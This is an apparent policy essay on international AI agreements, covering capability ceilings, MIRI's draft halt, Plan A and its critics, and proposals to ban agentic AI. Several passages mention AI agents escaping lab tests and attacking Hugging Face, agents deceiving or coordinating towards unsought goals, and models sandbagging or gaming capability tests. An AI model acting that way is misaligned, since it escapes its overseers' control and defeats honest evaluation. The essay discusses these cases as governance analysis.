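In March 2026, a play-money market on Mantic gave a 23 per cent chance of a seriously enforced international moratorium on frontier development by the end of 2033. That is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus forecasts for a treaty that might only monitor AI, because a moratorium is far more demanding. Few people had traded in the market, so its estimate deserves little weight. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a higher chance, 40 per cent, that the United States would restrict compute capacity before 2050, but that allows nearly a quarter of a century.

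Forecasters can also underestimate how quickly attitudes change. In June 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 2.5 per cent chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons (*Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, 2024). None did so by the deadline, but nine months later OpenAI stopped training most of its capable models.

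## What could an international agreement limit?

Forecasts about "a treaty on AI" cover very different agreements, from one that could oblige two governments to tell each other about accidents to one that could stop them from making AI more capable at all. More restrictive agreements require each state to give up more.

### From a hotline to a halt

Incident notification is the mildest option. A state gives up some secrecy about its accidents but can still build whatever it likes. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is an example.

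A red line forbids a particular use of AI or a particular behaviour by an AI system. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted to let a machine make that decision, so they gave up little by promising this. Red lines on behaviour, such as a ban on AI that copies itself to other computers without permission, can require states to give up much more. A government can order its generals not to use AI in a certain way, but to stop AI systems from escaping, it has to make developers test their systems and hold back any that fail. In July, OpenAI would have breached a ban on unauthorised hacking by AI agents, although nobody at the company intended the attack on Hugging Face. A state that accepts such a rule gives up the right to run systems it can't be confident will comply,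 which may include its best ones.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call gave examples, such as bans on AI that controls nuclear weapons or impersonates people, but left governments to choose the lines, which made it easy to sign. With less than a month left before that deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

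Under a capability ceiling, a state gives up all AI above a certain level, regardless of its intended use. The highest proposed ceiling is a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so such a ban wouldn't require anyone to give up an existing system. But it would let companies race up to the limit, and they can't reliably predict which training run will cross it. A workable ban therefore needs a second, lower limit that inspectors can measure.

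A slowdown sets a ceiling on AI capability that rises on an agreed schedule. The leading state gives up the chance to make its lead decisive, and the state behind forgoes overtaking it. In a halt, the ceiling stays at or below today's level until the parties agree to lift it. They can keep using the AI they have, but they give up the medical, commercial and military gains from anything better. Limits on agentic AI are separate from the ceiling, because a state could ban systems that act on their own at any level of capability.

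### OpenAI's yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a capability ceiling, a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A ceiling defined relative to people would not loosen over time, whereas a cap on compute loosens every year as developers learn to do more with the same chips. It would also let companies build AI somewhat more capable than people, which a halt would forbid.

To enforce such a limit, inspectors would need a scale that works for both people and machines. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity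 of 10, as if it were picking at random from ten words.

Predicting text is a poor proxy for the abilities that worry people. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that even small language models predicted text better than humans did. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it could barely write a working program. Developers also now improve their models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity. And a company could make a model's predictions look less certain during the test, which would raise its perplexity without reducing its abilities.

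A government could therefore comply with a perplexity limit while its companies built something far more dangerous than the negotiators had in mind. Tests of what a system can do, such as the length of task it can finish, would measure the danger more directly. But a capable system might underperform on purpose, as researchers in *AI 2027* suspect Agent-4 of doing.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for the halt that their institute, MIRI, favours. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states might join the council later, and the coalition would try to bring in every country. Scher and colleagues thought that the nearest Chinese company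 would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

The draft limits the compute used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model from scratch in the same way. People could still use existing models.

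Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit makes sense given the training caps. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold, above which training must be monitored, and about four years to reach the upper one, above which it is banned. The owner of a hidden cluster this size could break the ban sooner by linking it to others.

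The draft also restricts research, and this is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could use 10^22 FLOP to match a banned model that takes 10^24 today, and the training would go unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress. A method unlike today's might need few specialised chips, in which case inspectors would learn little from counting them.

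The coalition would ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use methods from an approved list, so a new method in one of their training runs would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. The ban would severely restrict those researchers. A government that accepted it would have to stop its citizens from publishing, and in some cases pursuing, ideas about software.

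Scher and colleagues don't expect any government to sign such an agreement today. They propose to start with confidence-building and transparency measures, then add more demanding steps as political will grows. Arms control has usually developed this way, but the approach is hard to reconcile with their argument against waiting. They want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because after that inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the July attack were already trained, so a ban on new training would not have stopped them.

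The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of preventing misaligned AI. They also want consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions require a lot of judgement to assess, and a government that thought it could win a renewed race would have a motive to declare them met.

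### The story of Plan A

The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, retells it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In one scenario, AI research speeds towards an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s. Repeated shocks, like the one Anthropic's Mythos model caused, persuade the US government that it is losing control. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Analysts keep telling the government that China will gain a dangerous advantage if America slows down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

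In the story, China accepts the agreement because it shares American fears about disruption and extinction, and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The story has America make only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when cheating benefits it. The argument therefore depends on China seeing the agreement as in its interest, which is open to doubt. If Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, as McGuire thinks they do, a tie will appeal to them less than it does in the story.

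In *Total research transparency would be nice*, the first deal is a crude stopgap that the two governments put together in a hurry. They declare where their computing power is and stop all new training, while companies keep serving customers with existing models. Inspectors then move almost all AI chips into data centres that both sides can audit.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together, at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when it reaches about the level of the best human experts. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment and on most of humanity's other problems.

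Nobody assumes these expert systems are trustworthy, so they work in data centres built to contain them, and AI from other companies and countries monitors them. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so in his story people delay building one. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the AI's alignment, governments give it the final say over a few matters, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says he chose this timing only for the narrative and that humanity could wait until 2100 if necessary.

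### The terms of Plan A

Kokotajlo set out four principles behind the deal in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The first is to buy time by banning runaway intelligence explosions while allowing progress at a more ordinary pace.

The second is total research transparency. Companies have to publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, but customers' conversations stay private. Outside scientists could then check safety claims, and the public could see what values a company was training into its AI. The trained models stay closed, because a covert project could use a stolen or published one to begin its own intelligence explosion.

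Kokotajlo's third principle is to spread AI widely. He thinks the first two would largely achieve this, because companies that are behind can catch up when the leaders publish their methods and can't speed ahead. In the scenario, several companies in several countries have equally capable systems by the mid-2030s. This is a large concession for the United States, which gives up its lead, and for its companies, whose profits would fall sharply according to the scenario.

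The last principle is that progress should be reversible. In the scenario, the world keeps building data centres during the slowdown, so a race that began after the deal collapsed would be much faster than one today. To prevent this, each country puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds in Mongolia, and China builds in Canada.

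The economy would still grow very fast during this slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that the American economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year in 2032–33, and that the governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" paid from the proceeds of AI. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted Plan A, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

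### Why not stop altogether?

The scenario also describes Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier development. In a reply beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's writers told a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The version the writers prefer lasts at least three to five years and then lets development resume more slowly than in Plan A. This shutdown would be much shorter than the halt MIRI has in mind.

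They prefer Plan A mainly because agreements break down. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. If a deal collapses after three years of Plan A, researchers will have spent those years learning from more capable AI systems, some of which will have helped with alignment. After three years of Plan S, they will have gained time but done much less research.

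They also worry about hidden chips. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips. A country such as China might use the remaining 1.5 per cent for a covert project, but the authors calculate that it would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI system, and inspectors could no longer keep up. A long halt would also leave the world exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which advanced AI might help prevent.

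Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the risk that an international slowdown or pause would collapse or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent. At the midpoint of that range, and if the risk stayed constant, a deal would have about a 39 per cent chance of lasting ten years intact (0.625² ≈ 0.39). Plan A needs ten years, so on these numbers it would probably fail before it finished. A halt of several decades would face the same problem. Lifland guesses that better AI would help to stabilise the deal, although he isn't confident of this.

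Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people who work on alignment with AI's help will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer may be to back off, and that people probably wouldn't listen. If they did, the evidence that Plan A produced might persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

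His objection concerns the hardest job in Plan A, which is deciding whether the next systems are safe each time the ceiling rises. Regulators have to get this right every time, using evidence that a deceptive AI may have shaped and under pressure from companies that want to proceed. Under Plan S, they only have to refuse until there is very strong agreement that it is safe to go on. But a halt only postpones these judgements, since the one in MIRI's draft also has to end one day. Regulators might then judge better after years more research, or they might have learned little because they had no advanced systems to study.

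The two designs also differ on research into more powerful training methods, which MIRI would ban and Plan A would make companies publish. One critic of the AI Futures Project argued that open research would probably reveal a method so efficient that nobody could control its use. He wanted to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearance, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of a very efficient method, either could use it without the other knowing.

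One Plan A author replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if there were the political will for them. Plan A also lets regulators ban dangerous methods and steer companies towards improvements that need a lot of compute. This protects the deal only as long as the best methods need a lot of compute to use. If someone found one that needed little, every covert project could use it once it was published.

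### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has the most detailed objection to Plan A. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with flammable structures. Plan A holds back progress in software but lets computing power grow by a factor of about 100 between 2030 and 2033, and by another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (5², or 25 times faster), and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (5⁴, or about 600 times faster).

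A cheat could also start using all the training methods that companies had published and regulators had banned. Each government would know that a rival might gain a decisive advantage within a week, and would be tempted to move first.

Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. Suppose America breaks the deal. If China destroys America's data centres, America will destroy China's. If China joins the race instead, both countries keep their data centres. Destroying them would also leave China further behind, because only the chips in storage would survive, and these match each country's stock before the deal. On Plan A's figures, America has less than twice China's compute in 2040, but would have ten times as much afterwards. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and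 so most of their economies.

Vulnerable data centres may be dangerous even if no government breaks the agreement. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that a false alarm could lead a government to seize or attack another's data centres before it lost its own. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because submarines can survive a first strike, so a government has time to check whether an alarm is real.

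Forethought's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would struggle to demolish thousands of valuable data centres. Davidson concedes that improving AI through more compute is probably safer in itself, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text. Software also leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware. He is unsure which approach is better overall, but would start with software because it keeps more options open.

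This is a good argument for limiting construction early, but a weaker one for leaving software unrestricted. If algorithms improve at the pace MIRI estimates, the number of chips inspectors can safely ignore falls by two-thirds each year. How much Davidson's warning about dry tinder matters also depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion will almost certainly kill everyone has little reason to worry about it going faster. The warning is more serious for someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent the explosion, because Plan A would supply the compute.

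Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China, which would nearly catch up in compute and gain access to American algorithms. If the deal then failed, China might win the race and set up a worldwide dictatorship. He is still sympathetic to the plan, and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Lives, growth and state power

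If AI would have cured diseases, any delay to it may mean that more people die. Alexander takes this objection seriously, and writes that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst possible bets. He replies that Plan A would still bring faster growth than most AI enthusiasts expect, and perhaps a cure for cancer by 2035. If AI improves slowly anyway, the ceiling will seldom constrain anyone. But the initial pause and the loss of trade secrets would still be expensive, so someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has good reason to oppose the plan.

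Supporters of MIRI's halt can't promise fast growth. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the halt's costs, including those to industry and financial markets. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths during a ten-year halt, or 60 million in total. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by roughly 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives on average. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the halt would have to lower it by roughly 3.7 points.

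A halt that removed half the risk would pass either test if the risk is anywhere near 10 per cent, but no halt could pass either if the risk is one in a thousand. The benefit also depends on how much the halt reduces the risk, and a halt that broke down and led to a faster race might not reduce it at all.

Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the British government, objects to the power that Plan A gives the state. Monitoring equipment that detects cheating won't necessarily prevent abuse by the government that runs it, and he thinks the scenario understates how often states have used such machinery for repression. He also doubts that the Chinese public would ever see what its regulators were doing. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government can already inspect data centres and take over companies' production if it wants to, and that Plan A would let the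 public and foreign governments see what it sees.

The reply works better for the United States than for China. American journalists and courts could use published research to challenge a regulator, but a Chinese citizen who did so might go to prison. MIRI's draft has the same weakness, since it requires states to track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would have acquired the monitoring powers long before they needed them.

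Governments can sign an agreement before they settle the whole dispute. Plan A and MIRI's halt both begin by locating chips, monitoring their use and stopping large training runs, so governments can agree on those steps first and decide once the pause is in place whether to resume after two years or twenty. The rules on publishing research are harder to postpone, because nobody can take back a training method after its release. This is a case for showing new methods only to inspectors at first and releasing them later, even though outside scientists couldn't check the companies' safety claims in the meantime.

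## Could states agree not to build agentic AI?

MIRI's proposed halt and the AI Futures Project's Plan A would both limit how capable AI may become. States could instead limit what AI does by itself, by agreeing not to build agentic AI. Companies could then keep building more capable models, as long as people decided what to do with the models' answers.

### The case for a ban

Most stories about losing control of AI involve a system with goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 deceives its makers and designs a successor that is loyal to it. A system that only estimated probabilities would have no such plan.

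Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gives the reasoning behind this with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to do both even if its developers never asked for either. Developers also can't reliably choose an agent's goals. They may describe a goal badly and leave a loophole, or the agent may learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but bad behaviour in use.

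Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be brilliant but have almost no affordances. They think removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control, and they would keep the intelligence. A model can predict a protein's shape or find an error in a proof without a goal of its own, because the person using it supplies the purpose.

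The incidents of 2026 fit the argument because, as Bengio noted in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. But agents are also the systems that companies give tools and network access, so the incidents don't show how an equally capable system without goals would behave.

A ban on agentic AI would do much less to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could ask a non-agentic system to design a biological weapon or write election propaganda. A government worried mainly about terrorists, or about one company controlling the systems that give the best advice, would gain little from a ban.

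In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three, which he calls Tool AI. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but can't do much besides drive. To keep companies from building systems with all three properties, he proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI. Developers of such systems would also face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm whether or not they were careless. Makers of more limited systems would be exempt from this liability.

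Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face would forbid much less in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They oppose only agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

### Scientist AI

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop what he and his colleagues call a Scientist AI. It is based on an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and has no preference about what happens in it. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the plausible theories, with more weight on those that are simple and fit the data well. If two theories fit equally well and only one of them predicts that a drug is poisonous,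 the machine reports a substantial risk of poisoning. Ordinary training might by chance produce a system that relies only on the theory in which the drug is harmless.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the plan into a mathematical argument. Before training, software relabels most text as a claim that somebody made. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company made the statement. The model, called the Predictor, must work out separately whether the product is safe. Training scores the Predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people use its answers, so it has no incentive to flatter users or steer events.

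They argue that this process is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because serious harm would take many false answers that all erred in the same direction. Suppose a disaster required 20 false reassurances and the Predictor had a one in ten chance of giving each by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. A hidden goal would link the mistakes and make this calculation invalid. The proof therefore holds only if training doesn't push the Predictor towards such a goal, even by accident.

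Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They specify what the relabelling has to achieve but don't provide a finished method for it, and the proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that contain a Predictor. Even LawZero, the main developer of the alternative, doesn't expect the world to do without agents, and it is now researching these larger systems, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

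In September 2026 Canada and Germany backed LawZero with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The sum is less than 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Nobody has built a Scientist AI on the scale of a frontier model, so a government can't yet know how much capability it would lose by switching to one. Bengio wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems now, without waiting to find out, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

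### A chemist and her laboratory

A tool can easily become an agent. Suppose a chemist asks a model why her reaction gives a poor yield. The model offers two explanations, damp solvent and excess heat, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. When she asks what would happen if she dried the solvent, the model predicts a 90 per cent chance of a better yield if damp is to blame and a 10 per cent chance if heat is. She dries it, the yield improves, and the probability that damp was to blame rises to 90 per cent (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9). The model has helped her do science, but she has taken every action.

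Her colleague then writes a short program that asks the model for possible experiments and picks the one most likely to settle the question. The program sends the instructions to a robotic bench, adds the result to its next question, and repeats these steps until the yield passes 95 per cent. The model is the same file and answers the same sort of question as before. But the whole system now acts on the world and takes many steps to pursue a goal, which is written in a line of the colleague's program.

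Real laboratories are moving in this direction. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, published *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), which describes early systems connected to automated laboratories. These systems form hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps without realising it, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back what happened. They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would withhold any answer too likely to cause harm. That protects against customers who access the model through its developer. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the model can leave the guardrail out, so a ban on agents would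 also have to keep the most capable models closed.

The danger of the loop depends on the questions the program sends to the Predictor. A question about which experiment would best separate two explanations would get an answer about chemistry. But if the question is what a determined agent would do to raise the yield by any means, the correct answer might be to disable the fire alarm. A Predictor with no goals would answer both questions accurately, and a program that doesn't screen the answers would act on either.

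### Writing the definition

Negotiators could define an agent by its autonomy, by the length of task it completes or by its permissions. The result for the chemist's laboratory depends on which definition they choose. For the task-length definition, the table is based on an assumed ban on AI doing any task that would take a skilled person more than a day.

| Arrangement | Autonomy, on Mitchell and colleagues' scale | Task length | Permissions |
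|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers one short question | Simple processor | Allowed | None |
| Model writes a plan that would take a chemist a week | Simple processor | Banned | None |
| Model chooses an instrument and settings; chemist approves each run | Tool call | Allowed | Instruments, with approval |
| Program repeats the cycle for a week unattended | Multi-step agent | Depends on whether the week counts as one task | Instruments, without approval |
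| Model also writes and runs new control software | Fully autonomous agent | Depends on whether the week counts as one task | Instruments and code, without approval |

Mitchell and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides rather than its human developers. A "router", for example, only chooses between paths that a person has written. A treaty could ban the top level or the top two. But coding agents already write and run code, and they stay below the top level only while the limits around them hold. In July, agents got past such limits when they escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, so a state could break such a ban by accident and find out afterwards.

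An advantage of task length is that METR already measures it. But task length reflects a system's ability more than its agency. A legal test based on it would ban the week-long plan, even though the chemist can read and reject it, and might allow a program that splits a week of unattended work into ten-minute jobs.

Permissions are easier to write down. A treaty could list what an AI system may not reach without a person's approval, such as bank accounts, laboratory instruments or the files that contain the model itself. Internet access is harder to restrict, because many useful products need it and an agent that has it can do a great deal. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could now lead an organisation entirely remotely. Permissions are still the best starting point, because they apply to the installed system, including the software around the model, and that software turned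 the chemist's tool into an agent.

Goal-directedness, the property Bengio most wants to remove from AI, would make a poor legal test because it would cover chess programs, which no government wants to ban. Bengio and his colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and give the example of a chess program that prefers winning to losing.

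Negotiators might try to avoid these problems by banning any model that somebody could turn into a capable agent. This rule would in effect limit how capable any general model could be, because a program like the colleague's works with almost any capable general model.

### What states would give up

The idea of avoiding agents is older than today's language models. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that developers build "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, showing the best route and leaving the driving to the user. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such tools for two reasons. An agent is worth more to a business because it can act without waiting for a person. It can also become more intelligent by choosing which data to learn from, which experiments to try and how long to think about a problem.

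The case for Scientist AI partly answers the second point. A program can choose a good experiment without being an agent if it can calculate which result would best separate the competing theories, as the colleague's program did. So far, developers have moved in the direction Gwern expected by rewarding models for completing tasks.

His first point matters more in some kinds of work than in others. If each run on the robotic bench takes four hours, the unattended program can do six a day. If the chemist has to start each run and works from nine to five, she can do three, at nine, one and five o'clock, so the rule halves her output. A software agent that takes an action every ten seconds would lose far more. With a five-minute human check before each action, it would take 31 times as long, and nobody would pay for it.

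Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more hopeful in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that customers want particular jobs done, such as a translation or an engineering design, and that many separate AI services, each with a limited task, budget and time, could together do everything people want from a superintelligence. None of these services would need long-term goals. This is a good reply to the claim that competition must lead to one all-purpose agent, but it is a weaker defence of a ban, because a service that spends a week designing a bridge with little direction is agentic AI under most definitions. Drexler also expected services to automate AI research, which could cause an intelligence explosion without any single agent in charge.

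Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion today, counting future earnings. That is 100 years of world output, which Aguirre puts at $100 trillion a year. Nobody knows how much of that value would remain under a ban on agents. Aguirre thinks tools could transform medicine, science and education, but a company that hopes to replace its staff needs agents.

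After the Shenzhen summit, President Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. A ban on agents would be hard to reconcile with that condition. It would have been easier in March 2025, when Aguirre wrote that autonomy lagged behind AI's other abilities. A ban then would have stopped products that companies were planning to build, whereas a ban now would take working agents away from the companies that use them, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

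States would also worry about defence. A government that gave up agents would have to respond at human speed to an attack by a rival's agents, or by agents that had escaped from a rival's laboratory. The players in RAND's exercise wanted more AI for cyber defence after the simulated robot attacks, and real officials would probably want any ban to exempt agents used for that purpose. Agents that can find and repair weaknesses in a network can usually exploit them too, so the exemption would allow some of the most dangerous systems.

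### What an inspector could see

An inspector could not tell from the chemist's model which way the laboratory used it, because the file is the same in both cases. Counting chips wouldn't help either, since both uses can run on the same chips.

Records of use would reveal more. If the model runs in a data centre, the logs show who sent questions and how often. A chemist might ask 50 questions in a day, while a program could send thousands and include the latest results in each. But a university with a thousand chemists also sends thousands of questions. To tell the program from the university, the inspector might have to read the questions, which would expose the customers' secrets. If the program runs on the chemist's own computer, the data centre receives only a series of questions about chemistry. If the model also runs on that computer, there may be nothing for a foreign inspector to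 see.

Training leaves better evidence for inspectors. Bengio and colleagues require that a Predictor learn only from a fixed set of data, with no reward that depends on the effects of its answers. They intend this as a safety measure, but negotiators could adapt it into a treaty ban on large training runs that reward a model for completing long tasks. Inspectors could check the training records for practice environments, scores and the software that links them. A company could falsify the records, but it would have to do so for a large project that many employees know about.

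This rule would cover the deliberate production of strong agents but not the chemist's homemade one. Developers would have to give up a lot, because they already use such rewards widely, including for ordinary skills such as programming. The rule would also miss some agents. A model that has only learned to predict human text can imitate people who have goals, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a second source of unwanted agency.

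### Human control of military force

States could restrict only certain uses of agentic AI. Washington and Beijing have already discussed one such restriction, on military decisions. Both governments' accounts of the 2024 Biden–Xi meeting in Lima included the leaders' statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

This covers a single decision, but an important one. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American warning computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. An AI agent with authority to respond might have done so before anyone found it.

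The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is broader and less certain. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and The Straits Times quoted him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's remarks with the report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, which includes only Xi's general call for the two countries to keep AI under human control. His call was one leader's proposal, and it didn't mention military operations. Both governments reported the 2024 statement, but the claim that the leaders agreed on a military rule in 2026 rests on the American account.

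The words "major" and "involved" are also vague. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, a human was involved in launching the operation. Both armies could keep developing autonomous weapons under this rule, and the United States plans to. According to Frudd, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in American military AI, but Congress hasn't passed either.

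Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI, which helps explain why it was possible. Neither country has to give up a model or a customer. For the same reason, the understanding does little to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of a company's safety exercise, not a military operation.

### Approval for listed actions

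A treaty could also require civilian agents to get human approval for a list of dangerous actions. The list might include making certain toxic chemicals, ordering certain DNA sequences, copying a frontier model to another computer and switching off the software that monitors an agent. The chemist could let her program run all night as long as it did nothing on the list.

The approval has to be built into the equipment, because an agent that has escaped won't ask for permission. A robotic bench, for example, can be programmed not to make a listed chemical until a named person enters a code. Inspectors could test the bench without knowing anything about the model that controls it. Copying a model is harder to block this way, because an agent that is good at hacking may be able to break into the computer that enforces the rule.

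An agent can also do harm through steps that aren't on any list. Mitchell and colleagues warn that actions that look safe one at a time may be dangerous in combination. A person who approves 300 requests a day will soon stop reading them. A non-agentic model could help by estimating the risk of each proposed action and passing only the doubtful ones to a human. *AI Safety* describes this arrangement for an agent that wants to install a software patch, but Bengio and colleagues add that the checking model must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

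### A ban on automated AI research

A ban on AI that carries out AI research by itself would do the most to prevent an intelligence explosion. Plan A bans runaway explosions with the same aim. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so this ban would affect far fewer people than a ban on all agents, and the chemist and most other users could carry on as before.

The rule should cover automated research itself and not just agents. As with Drexler's services, a company could divide its research among a hundred narrow systems, none with a goal beyond its own small task, and still improve its models quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' threshold for automated research, a threefold increase in the speed of the whole process, would apply whether a company used agents or narrow systems. But the company would have to measure its own speed, and it could choose a method that understates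 the increase.

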